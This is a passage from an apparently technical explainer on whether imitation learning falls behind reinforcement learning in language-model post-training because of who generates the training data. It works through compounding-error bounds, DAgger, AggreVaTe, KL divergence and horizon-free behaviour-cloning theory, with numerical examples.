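# Does Imitation Fall Behind Because of Who Generates the Training Data?

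## What is the capability gap, and what might explain it?

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two ways of training a system that acts in steps. In imitation learning, the system copies an expert's recorded actions, while in reinforcement learning it acts by itself, receives a score, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Companies that build large language models use both, commonly one after the other, during post-training, which turns a model that can continue any text into one that follows instructions, solves problems or operates tools.

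Models that only copy an expert often end up less capable than models that learn from a score. On the data-source explanation, this is because a copying model practises in situations the expert reached, but then has to act in situations it reached itself, partly through its own mistakes. On the reward explanation, it is because a score for success provides information that no collection of demonstrations contains. These explanations could both be partly true, but they have different practical implications. An expert who comments on the learner's own attempts could stand in for the reward if the data source is the cause, but would not be enough if the reward is.

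### A sum that goes wrong halfway

Suppose the prompt is 17 × 6 − 48. An expert writes "17 × 6 = 102, and 102 − 48 = 54". A small student model writes "17 × 6 = 112, and 112 − 48 = 64". The student subtracts correctly, but its product is ten too high.

A language model produces such a line one token at a time, a token being a word, a number or a piece of one. Its policy is the rule by which it picks the next token: a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the prefix, which is the prompt plus everything written so far. With x for the prompt and y for the response, the policy π gives a whole response the probability

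$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A complete response sampled this way is a rollout. The prefix corresponds to the state in robotics or board games. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that language is simpler than these because its environment is deterministic. The model adds each token to the end of the text, so its choice of token alone determines the next prefix.

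Behaviour cloning turns imitation into ordinary supervised learning. The states the expert visited are the inputs and the expert's actions are the labels. In language modelling the standard version is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) defines as behaviour cloning with the negative log-likelihood as its loss:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

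Here D is a fixed set of prompts and expert responses, and θ denotes the model's parameters. For the arithmetic problem above, the student is trained to predict "102" after the prefix "17 × 6 =", and later "48" after "17 × 6 = 102, and 102 −". No training prefix contains the mistake "112", because the expert never wrote it, so the student gets no direct guidance on whether to carry on from that mistake or go back and check.

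Reinforcement learning starts from the student's own rollout and scores it. The simplest score is an outcome reward, for instance 1 if the final number is 54 and 0 otherwise, and training maximizes its expected value:

$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

In the SFT formula, y comes from the dataset, whereas here it comes from the policy being trained. The student's rollout ends in 64 and gets a reward of zero. This reward is useful but coarse, because it applies equally to the correct subtraction and the incorrect multiplication. *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post by the AI company Thinking Machines, makes the same point with a similar arithmetic problem, in which the student learns that its answer is wrong but not where the error is.

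Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which reduces this problem by comparing rollouts for the same prompt. It samples a group of rollouts for each prompt and gives each rollout an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts reach 54, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct rollouts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect.

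On-policy data consists of rollouts from the current model or a nearly current version of it. All other data is off-policy, including human answers, another model's answers, and the student's own answers from an earlier stage of training. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this distinction, which concerns whose rollouts the learner trains on, from the older one between offline and online learning. Learning is offline if the dataset is fixed and online if it keeps growing through fresh interaction.

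### The size of the gap

In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 73 counting problems in two ways, using the same prompts and the same answer-checking program for both. On new problems of the same kind, the model trained with GRPO scored 77.8%. The model fine-tuned on correct answers, which Chaudhry had sampled once from the untrained model and filtered with the checker, scored 66.9%, about the same as the untrained model (67.3%).

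This is a gap in reliability on a single attempt. With 64 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 98% of a 100-problem sample, and no trained model did better. The result also comes from one synthetic task and one base model, and the fine-tuned model copied its own best answers instead of an expert's. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) tests something closer to plain imitation. It studies abductive reasoning, in which a model has to find the best explanation of some facts, and compares reinforcement learning with SFT on fixed, machine-written rationales for the same tasks in the same answer format. Reinforcement learning did better on every held-out task with Qwen3-4B, and on 9 of 11 with a 7-billion-parameter model.

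Imitation can even make a model worse. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), student models completed 24.3 to 43.1% of the tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, before training to clone an expert model's behaviour, and 15.0 to 19.1% afterwards. The expert completed 53.1%.

The gap is common but not universal, so an explanation of it has to allow for exceptions. In *DeReason*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained with both methods on the same set of mostly scientific problems, and SFT did better. SFT on the answers of a moderately capable model averaged 41.8, while reinforcement learning from the same base model averaged 37.6.

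### Why the plain comparison cannot identify the cause

Replacing SFT with reinforcement learning changes several things at once. The student writes the prefixes instead of the expert, so the training data include mistakes such as "17 × 6 = 112". The score depends on whether the final number is correct, rather than on agreement with the expert at every token. The update also lowers the probability of wrong answers, whereas SFT on expert answers has no wrong answers to train against. Finally, the training data change as the student improves, because they come from its own rollouts, while the SFT dataset stays fixed.

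Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough is as good as a feast*, list nearly the same factors: on-policy data, the training objective, and the joint use of right and wrong answers. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, add the optimization procedure and conclude that effects researchers have attributed to on-policy data may come from any of the changes that accompany it.

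Less obvious differences, such as the number of examples, can matter as much. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those twelve from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT scored lower on them, although it did as well on mathematics. But reinforcement learning had used eight rollouts per prompt, and SFT only one. When SFT was given as many correct rollouts as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000, most of the difference disappeared. With the full 138,000 rollouts, SFT matched reinforcement learning, even though about 98,000 of the examples it imitated ended in a wrong answer. A reader of the original comparison could easily have credited the reward with an advantage that came from the amount of data.

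There are similar doubts about the work that made the gap famous. Chu and colleagues coined the phrase "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" in 2025, based on results from synthetic tasks. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), they trained for relatively few passes over the data, and many later studies used small or early base models. Other comparisons measured whether a model kept its old skills, which is a separate question from whether it gained new ones.

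Chaudhry tried to separate the effects of these differences but only partly succeeded. In an extra experiment, the student sampled fresh answers between three rounds of fine-tuning and still copied only the correct ones. Accuracy rose to 70.1%, recovering 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, or about 30%. The other 7.7 points reflect all the remaining differences: GRPO used failed answers, compared answers within groups, renewed its data 300 times instead of three, and had a higher learning rate. GRPO also had more rollouts on this set of problems, but that probably matters little, since it led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other sets where the number of rollouts was equal. The 30% estimate is also uncertain, because running the same model on a different machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points.

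### Two questions instead of one

We can classify any training method by who writes the prefixes and by what the learner receives at each one. Together, these two distinctions give four categories.

| | The signal is an expert's choice | The signal is a reward or a preference |
|---|---|---|
| **Another policy writes the prefixes** | Behaviour cloning; SFT on expert answers | Offline preference training |
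| **The learner writes the prefixes** | DAgger; on-policy distillation | Online reinforcement learning |

SFT and reinforcement learning differ both in who generates the training data and in the kind of signal the learner receives, so comparing them confounds the two effects. Other methods mix these features. In DAgger, an algorithm from robotics research, the learner acts and an expert labels the states it reaches. On-policy distillation applies this to language models, with the student writing the text and a stronger teacher model scoring or labeling each token. Offline preference training uses a fixed collection of answer pairs in which a judge has marked the better one, so the signal is evaluative but the learner did not write the text.

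Some methods don't fit neatly into one cell. Chaudhry's single-round fine-tuning used samples from an old version of the learner and a reward that served only as a filter, so it belongs in the upper right cell, but each round of fresh sampling moves it down. Moving from the left column to the right changes the kind of signal and usually makes it sparser too, because an expert's choice supplies a target for every token, while an outcome reward supplies one number per rollout.

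### Forward and reverse KL

In the left-hand column the learner tries to match a teacher, and there are two common ways to measure how far off it is. Both are versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL). Write p for the teacher's probabilities for the next token at a given prefix, q for the student's, and v for a token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}, \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}.$$

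Forward KL averages the disagreement over the tokens the teacher would choose, while reverse KL averages it over the tokens the student would choose. Both are zero when the teacher's and student's distributions are identical.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "102" and "112". After "17 × 6 =" the teacher gives them probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and the student gives them 0.5 each. With natural logarithms, forward KL is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5), which is 0.64. Reverse KL is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), which is 1.61. Reverse KL is larger because the student puts half its probability on a token that the teacher almost never uses. If the teacher instead gives 0.5 to each of two good ways to begin the solution, and the student gives 0.99 to one and 0.01 to the other, forward KL becomes 1.61 and reverse KL 0.64. Forward KL is high when the student leaves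 out something the teacher does, so minimizing it tends to spread the student's probability over everything the teacher does. Reverse KL can stay low when the student concentrates on only one of the teacher's options.

nrehiew's blog post *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* shows that SFT minimizes forward KL. Forward KL equals the cross-entropy between teacher and student, which is the SFT loss, minus the teacher's entropy, which training cannot change. Reverse KL is closer to reinforcement learning than its place in the table suggests. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin et al., 2026) shows that its gradient has the form of a policy-gradient update in which each token v earns the reward log p(v) − log q(v). At the step where the sum goes wrong in the two-token example, the student would earn +0.68 for writing "102" and −3.91 for writing "112". This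 reward measures agreement with the teacher, whereas an outcome reward would credit any route to 54, including one the teacher does not know.

Practitioners usually pair forward KL with the teacher's prefixes and reverse KL with the student's, because the KL between whole responses decomposes into per-token KLs averaged over those prefixes. But either KL can be computed at any prefix, so researchers can vary prefix source and KL direction independently.

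### What would count as evidence

The two explanations lead to different predictions for the mixed cells. If the source of the data is the main cause, on-policy distillation and DAgger should close most of the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning without any outcome reward, while offline preference training should still lag despite its evaluative signal. The gap should also widen on long tasks, where the student has more chances to leave the expert's path. nrehiew favors this explanation and regards on-policy data as what on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning have in common.

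If the reward explanation is right, both predictions reverse. Offline preference training should do well because its data already contains judgements of better and worse, and a student trained only to match a teacher should stop improving at the teacher's level, wherever the prefixes come from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, states that imitation can reach whatever someone can demonstrate but "cannot reach anything you can only judge."

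Each ingredient may also need the other, so both mixed cells would perform poorly. On-policy data didn't help when the signal was empty. When Chaudhry ran GRPO with random rewards, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 47.7%, though this was a single run.

Two complications limit what a result in these cells can prove. First, many teachers in on-policy distillation were themselves trained with reinforcement learning. If a student catches up with such a teacher, that shows on-policy imitation can pass on a skill, but not whether the skill could have arisen without a reward. Second, when offline preference training falls short, the cause may be that the collected answers have little in common with what the student writes, or simply that the preference labels are poor. Only a comparison that holds label quality fixed can distinguish these two causes.

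## How do small errors compound when a learner only copies?

The data-source explanation comes from robotics and is much older than language models. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University by copying a human driver, using pairs of camera images and steering angles. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, uses a simpler case, a car in a video game, to explain what tends to go wrong. The human driver keeps to the middle of the road, so almost all the training images show the road from there. Sooner or later the learner steers a little differently from the human, and the car drifts to a position where the image is unlike those in the training set. The learner is more likely to err on this image than on a familiar one, and a second error takes the car closer to the edge.

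In ordinary supervised learning, mislabelling one photograph does not change the next one, but in a task with many steps, each action affects the next input. A test on held-out expert data cannot detect the resulting problem, because those data contain only situations the expert encountered. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that learns to brake whenever it braked a moment ago, since this rule predicts a human driver's behaviour almost perfectly. If the car brakes once by mistake, it keeps braking.

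### Deriving the quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has H steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and write J(π) for the expected total loss of a policy π. The expert π\* always takes the same action in a given state. At step t, the cloned policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε_t, measured on the states the expert reaches at that step. A held-out test on expert demonstrations estimates ε, the average of these probabilities over all H steps.

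Until its first error, the clone has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in one of the expert's states. The probability that its first error comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t. From then on, nothing in the training data constrains its behaviour, and in the worst case it pays the full cost at every remaining step, including step t itself. That makes H − t + 1 steps. Adding up over all the places where the first error could fall gives

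$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon_t\,(H-t+1) \;\le\; H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon_t \;=\; H^2\varepsilon.$$

H is squared in H²ε because a longer task has more steps where the first error can occur and more later steps that the error can affect. If each error affected only the step where it happened and left the clone's error rate unchanged, the loss would be Hε. The difference between Hε and H²ε is the compounding error. But the loss cannot exceed H, so the quadratic growth stops once H reaches about 1/ε.

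### Small tasks that reach the bound

If the error rate is the same at every step, the first sum above is εH(H+1)/2, about half the bound. The sum reaches the full H²ε only if the errors come early. Consider a task with one decision that matters, at the start. The right action leads to a good state where every later step has zero cost, and the wrong action costs 1 and leads to a bad state. The expert always chooses correctly, so it never sees the bad state. Suppose the clone chooses wrongly at the start with probability Hε, makes no errors in the good state, and takes a costly action at every step in the bad state.

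Averaged over the H steps of the expert's path, the clone's error rate is only ε, because H − 1 of those steps are easy. But with probability Hε it incurs a loss of H, so its expected loss is H²ε. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the loss in the earlier paper's own example as (1 − εH)J(π\*) + H²ε, which also equals H²ε when the expert's loss, J(π\*), is zero.

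*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) uses a similar process for tasks without a fixed end, in which each step counts for a fraction γ of the one before. The policy acts once and then stays in one of two states forever. The expert picks one of these states with probability 0.9, and the clone picks it with probability 0.85. The starting state makes up only 1 − γ of the expert's discounted time, so this difference barely affects the average error, even though the choice made there determines where the policy stays from then on.

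An example closer to language comes from Kääriäinen, who studied sequence prediction in 2006. A model trains to predict each symbol from the correct previous symbol, and at test time it has to use its own previous symbol instead. Ross and colleagues give the expected number of mistakes as

$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{H+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac12 .$$

Suppose a model is continuing a string of zeros in which each symbol should repeat the one before, but at each step it flips the symbol with probability ε. After the first flip, it copies ones faithfully, and every one is wrong until a second flip restores the zeros. The model makes a new error with probability only ε per step, but for small ε, the expected number of wrong symbols over H steps grows in proportion to H²ε.

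### What one error in a thousand costs

The effect of small errors depends on how each one affects the rest of the task. Suppose a learner has an error probability of ε = 0.001 at each step of a task with H = 100 steps. If an error ruins its own step and every later one, the chance that step t is lost is 1 − 0.999^t, which adds up to an average of 4.9 lost steps per attempt. If each error ruins only its own step, the average is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. If only the final result counts and any error spoils it, 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, of attempts fail.

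| Steps H | Bound H²ε | Steps lost if an error ruins all later steps | Steps lost if an error costs one step | Failed attempts if any error spoils the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 368 | 1 | 63% |

Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the loss by about 89 if an error ruins every step after it, and by 10 if it doesn't. At 1,000 steps the bound equals the length of the task, so it no longer limits the number of mistakes. In Kääriäinen's example, the model would make an average of 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps, slightly fewer than the 4.9 expected if errors were never undone, because a second error occasionally reverses the first.

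### DAgger

The clone has never been shown what to do after a mistake. The most direct remedy is to train a separate policy for each of the task's H steps. The first policy learns from the expert and makes the first decision. The expert then takes over, and the second policy learns from what the expert does next. This repeats for the remaining steps, so each policy trains on the same distribution of situations it will face in use, including those caused by earlier mistakes. But a task with thousands of steps would need thousands of policies, which is impractical.

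Ross and colleagues replaced the separate policies with a single one that trains repeatedly. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. Collect demonstrations from the expert and train a first policy on them.
2. Run the current policy on the task and record the states it visits.
3. Have the expert label each of these states with the action it would have taken there. The learner's own action is the one that takes effect, so the rollout continues from the learner's mistakes.
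4. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best on validation data.

Keeping the old data stops the policy from forgetting situations it has already learned to handle. The algorithm also lets the expert choose some actions in the early rounds, which can help when the first policies are poor and keep reaching the same useless states.

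Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a human expert and a simple linear controller that steered the kart along a track floating in space. They collected one lap of data per round, about 1,000 examples. With ordinary cloning, the kart kept falling off as often even as the expert supplied more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off. According to Bagnell, cloning averaged 3 to 4 falls per lap, its error on held-out data was close to its training error, and DAgger did better with the same number of expert examples. These results rule out overfitting and the amount of data as the main cause of the falls. The linear controller was also good enough for the task, since DAgger used the same one.

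Super Mario Bros. gave a similar result. The expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, and it always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck right against an obstacle because no demonstration began from that position. DAgger's policy encountered these positions during training and learned to get free. It travelled about 3,000 units per stage on average, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

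These experiments are good evidence that the source of the data can by itself cause a capability gap. Cloning and DAgger both learned from the expert's choice of action, and neither was scored on staying on the track or finishing the stage. The effect was much smaller in a third experiment, on handwritten words. There, a program read each letter using its image and the program's guess at the previous letter. Accuracy per letter was 83.6% when the program trained with correct previous letters and 85.5% with DAgger. The words averaged about eight letters, and a wrong guess had little lasting effect because the next image still showed the next letter clearly.

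### Recoverability

DAgger's theoretical guarantee depends on how much a mistake costs once the expert takes over. Write Q\*(s, a) for the expected remaining cost after action a in state s if the expert makes every later decision. A task has recoverability μ if

$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) \le \mu$$

for every action a and every state s that the learner can reach, at any step. Ross and colleagues write this quantity as u. It is about 1 if the expert can undo any mistake almost immediately, and can be as large as H if some mistakes are permanent. A low value of μ is therefore good.

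To see how μ enters the guarantee, start with a rollout in which the expert makes every decision. Hand the first decision to the learner, then the first two, and continue until the learner makes all H. Each handover changes one decision. It adds nothing to the cost if the learner agrees with the expert at that step, and at most μ if it disagrees. If the learner disagrees with probability ε on average over the states it reaches itself, the total extra cost is at most

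$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \mu H \varepsilon.$$

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to μH, DAgger produces a policy that comes within a constant of this bound. The guarantee applies to the best policy from those rounds, which may not be the last. It also assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, which can be true for linear models but generally isn't for neural networks. Bagnell reports that the method often works well in practice even where the proof does not apply.

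With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.1 lost steps if μ = 1 and 0.5 if μ = 5, compared with 10 for cloning. If μ = 100, the bound is also 10, so it is no better than the bound for cloning.

In the task with one important decision, DAgger helps only if the bad state has an exit. If there is one, the expert would leave at once, but the clone has never seen the exit because the expert never needed it. Under DAgger, the learner reaches the bad state, the expert marks the exit as the right action, and later policies learn to use it. A wrong first choice then leaves the learner in the bad state for a step or two instead of H. If there is no exit, the expert's advice in the bad state is useless, and the learner can only try to get the first decision right, which ordinary demonstrations already cover.

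*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves a more general version of this limit. In the worst case, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can query an expert during training. The proof constructs tasks in which the learner must eventually enter states it never saw in training and cannot recover from a wrong guess there. But when μ is much smaller than H, interactive learning can succeed with far fewer examples than cloning, according to earlier proofs cited in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023).

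Comparing H²ε with μHε for the same ε is slightly unfair to cloning, though. Cloning's ε is measured on the expert's states, while DAgger's is measured on the learner's, which are usually more varied. If no policy is flexible enough to imitate the expert across all of them, DAgger's ε will be large and its guarantee weak.

### When cloning does well anyway

The quadratic bound describes the worst case, and cloning often does far better. Spencer and colleagues cloned experts on seven standard control tasks, using 25 demonstrations for each, and in nearly every case the clone's score was within the expert's margin of error. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the clone averaged 4,605 and the expert 4,487. The largest shortfall was on Ant, another simulated robot, where the clone averaged 3,353 and the expert 4,186, with large variation between runs.

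Their explanation is that these tasks are easy for a flexible model. If the model can represent the expert's policy exactly, enough data will drive ε towards zero, leaving little error to compound. The linear controller in the racing game could not copy the human exactly, so some error always remained. Large language models are much more flexible than that controller. According to later theory, cloning with log-loss, the loss used in SFT, can also avoid the quadratic growth under certain conditions.

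Spencer and colleagues also identify a middle case in which the learner can't copy the expert exactly, but the expert visits every state the learner will reach, even if only rarely. Let C be the largest factor by which the learner visits any state more often than the expert does. Cloning loses at most the smaller of CμHε and H²ε. With H = 100, ε = 0.001, μ = 1 and C = 5, the bound is 0.5 steps. If the learner can reach a state the expert never visits, C is infinite and only the quadratic bound, H²ε, applies. C measures coverage, so broader demonstrations can provide some of the benefit that DAgger gets from running the learner.

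### AggreVaTe and the cost of different mistakes

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a road beside a cliff. Once the car has driven off the edge, the expert is very easy to imitate, because it would hold the wheel straight all the way down. A learner trained only to agree with the expert could therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

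Their algorithm, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), records the consequences of an action instead of the expert's choice. The learner runs until a random step and tries some action, then the expert takes over and finishes the task. The total cost of the expert's remaining steps, called the cost-to-go, becomes the training target for that action. The learner learns to choose actions with a low cost-to-go, so an action that leads over the cliff counts far more than a slightly clumsy turn. The factor μ disappears from the guarantee because the training error already measures how costly each mistake is.

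This added information requires someone to supply a cost and the expert to finish the task from each state where the learner tries an action. AggreVaTe is therefore partway between imitation and reinforcement learning. It can also fail if the expert is much better than any policy the learner can represent. Suppose the learner can take either a short, narrow road between two cliffs or a longer, safe road. The expert drives the narrow road without trouble, so its cost-to-go is low there, and AggreVaTe teaches the learner to take that road, where it will eventually fall.

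### When only the final answer counts

The quadratic bound assumes that a policy can lose reward at every step. Many language tasks give only a single reward between 0 and 1, for the final answer. A clone can then lose at most 1 in total, however early it goes wrong. Its expected loss is therefore at most the probability of making any error, which is at most Hε. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts the 2010 proof to tasks that end in success or failure and finds the same linear growth in H.

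DAgger's bound is still μHε, but μ is now at most 1. For a fixed μ, both bounds grow linearly with H, and DAgger's is lower only if μ is below 1. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, cloning loses at most 10 percentage points of accuracy. If μ is 0.05, DAgger loses at most half a percentage point, provided that its error rate on its own states is also 0.001.

In the sum from the previous section, an expert who takes over after "17 × 6 = 112" can correct the product to 102 and still reach 54, so the mistake does almost no harm. The expert can do nothing if the student has already submitted 64 as its final answer, or if a model operating a computer has deleted the only copy of a file. Strictly speaking, μ is 1 for every task of this kind that the learner can fail, because μ measures the harm from the worst possible mistake and a wrong final answer is always irreversible. But the handover argument also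 works with the actual harm from each mistake in place of the maximum. If most of a student's errors come early in a long solution and leave room for correction, expert labels on its own prefixes can still help considerably.

A decline in accuracy on longer tasks is weak evidence that imitation falls behind because of who generates the training data. A model that makes an error once in a thousand tokens, regardless of who wrote the prefix, would fail 9.5% of 100-token tasks and 63% of 1,000-token tasks if any error spoils the result. A more informative test is to give the student's flawed prefixes to the expert. If the expert usually reaches the right answer from them and the student doesn't, the expert could demonstrate a skill there that the student lacks. If the expert fails too, the mistake could no longer be corrected, and training on the student's own prefixes can help only by preventing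 it.

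## Does the compounding-error argument hold for language models?

The quadratic bound takes the clone's error rate ε as given. It leaves open how many demonstrations the clone needs to reach that rate, and whether longer tasks need more. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) presents the strongest theoretical challenge to the data-source explanation. It shows that if the clone trains with log-loss, as language models do, the number of demonstrations it needs does not grow with the horizon. This result requires that the total reward for a task has a fixed limit and that the set of policies the clone can represent is not too large. Without further assumptions, querying the expert online cannot improve on it.

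### Why the length of the task drops out

Since the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, minimizing the SFT loss means finding the policy that makes the complete demonstrations most likely. This is maximum likelihood estimation applied to whole trajectories, and a standard result from statistics limits its error. Let Π be a finite set of policies the learner can choose from, and suppose that it includes the expert's policy. After n demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ,

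$$d^2(\hat\pi,\pi^*) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here d is the Hellinger distance between the clone's trajectories and the expert's, which is zero when each trajectory is as likely under the clone as under the expert. The horizon H does not appear.

The next step turns this distance into lost reward. Take an expert that always chooses the same action in a given state, and let ρ be the probability that the clone and the expert disagree somewhere in a trajectory. Until they first disagree they are in the same states, so ρ is the same whichever of them is choosing the actions. The proof can therefore move from the expert's states to the learner's without picking up a factor of H. Foster and colleagues show that ρ is at most 4d². A trajectory with a disagreement loses at most R, the largest total loss possible on one task, which gives

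$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the clone loses at most 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. This bound is the same whether answers are 10 tokens long or 10,000. A neural network can represent infinitely many policies, so a measure of its capacity has to replace log|Π|. For a simple linear policy with d parameters, that measure is roughly d. Language models have far more parameters than fine-tuning has demonstrations, so using the parameter count would make the bound useless for predicting accuracy, but the bound is still useful for showing how the loss changes with H.

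This result is compatible with the quadratic bound. In the earlier task with one important decision, let p be the probability that the clone chooses wrongly at the start. This probability depends on how many demonstrations the clone has seen. Then ε = p/H, and the quadratic bound H²ε equals pH. If p is 0.01, the expected loss is 0.1 for 10 steps and 1 for 100 steps. The loss grows linearly because ε falls as the task gets longer. The earlier calculation showed quadratic growth because it held ε fixed while H increased.

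### What the theorem assumes

The most important condition is realizability, meaning the student can represent the expert's policy. For a language model, some setting of its weights would have to reproduce the expert's token probabilities after every prefix.

The theorem also depends on parameter sharing. A transformer uses the same weights for its first token and its thousandth, so a longer response does not require a larger set of policies. If a learner had separate parameters for each step, log|Π| would grow in proportion to H, and the extra factor of H would return. For deterministic experts, the loss after a fixed number of demonstrations grows as follows:

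| | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss of at most 1 per task | No growth with H | Proportional to H |
| Loss of up to 1 per step | Proportional to H | Proportional to H² |

Interaction with the expert can help in the right-hand column, where DAgger's bound replaces R with the recoverability μ. Language models belong in the left-hand column, where the comparison from the previous section changes. With H = 100, μ = 0.05 and a single reward for the final answer, DAgger's bound was 20 times lower than cloning's at the same error rate. For the same number of demonstrations, DAgger's bound is about five times higher, ignoring constants, because μH is 5 and R is 1. DAgger therefore loses its theoretical advantage, although a higher upper bound does not mean that it performs worse.

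Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive algorithm does better on every task. They construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every algorithm, online or offline, loses at least a constant times H/n, even though the expert can undo any mistake with a loss of 1. Interaction could fail to help if, for example, one prompt in every n calls for a rule that no other prompt reveals. Running the student won't make that prompt more common, so the student may never see it in n attempts, with or without an expert watching. The proof gives a worst-case result, so interaction could still help on particular tasks.

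Human writers and teacher models can phrase the same solution in many ways, so they are also not deterministic. With a random expert, the loss may shrink in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving the loss may take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. The number required still does not depend on the horizon H if the total reward is at most 1, but it can grow with H² if every step carries its own reward. Online learning cannot avoid that growth either.

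The slower term depends on how much the expert's random choices affect its expected result. It grows if a teacher sometimes guesses at a crucial step, but not if the teacher picks at random between two equally good ways to begin a solution.

### The experiments

Foster and colleagues tested the theorem by training an expert network and then a clone of it. The clone had the same architecture but fresh weights, so it could in principle match the expert exactly. They varied H from 50 to 500 in two environments and scaled the rewards so that longer tasks did not offer more total reward. In Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, the clone's shortfall was largely independent of H. In Beamrider, an Atari game, it shrank slightly as H increased, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more examples. In a simple driving game with obstacles, it grew slightly.

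The experiment closest to language modelling provides the weakest support for a horizon-free result. A small GPT-2 model learned to complete strings of three kinds of brackets, closing them in the right order, and a second model learned to imitate it. The reward was 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise, so the theory predicts that the clone's shortfall should not grow with H if the task stays equally complex. But the shortfall did grow with H. The researchers argue that longer strings require a more complex expert, and point out that a measure based on the size of the expert's weights also increased with H. This explanation fits the theorem, since a more complex expert needs a larger set of policies. But the size of the weights is only an indirect measure of complexity, and the experiment did not hold complexity fixed while varying length.

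The experiments also don't show that log-loss caused the good results. Squared error did about as well in Walker2d and the driving game. In theory, log-loss matters most when training stops short of a perfect fit. H can then multiply the remaining training error if the loss counts mismatched actions, but not if it is log-loss.

### When the student cannot represent the teacher

A small student often cannot match a large teacher exactly, however much data it sees. Statisticians call this misspecification. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares the model that training selects in this case with the best model the student could represent. If the best model is at squared Hellinger distance m from the teacher, training with log-loss on sequences of H tokens can select a model whose squared distance is of order mH,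 up to the maximum possible value.

For example, suppose a teacher writes ordinary solutions 99.9% of the time and uses an unusual notation in the other 0.1%. Model A reproduces the ordinary solutions perfectly, but gives each token of the unusual notation only a hundredth of the teacher's probability. Model B reproduces the unusual notation perfectly, but has a 50% chance of getting one crucial step wrong in every ordinary solution. Model A is clearly better, because B gets half the ordinary solutions wrong. For a response of H tokens, A's extra log-loss averages 0.001 × H × ln 100, which is 0.46 for 100 tokens and 4.6 for 1,000. B's is about ln 2, or 0.69, at either length. Training therefore selects A for short responses and B for long ones.

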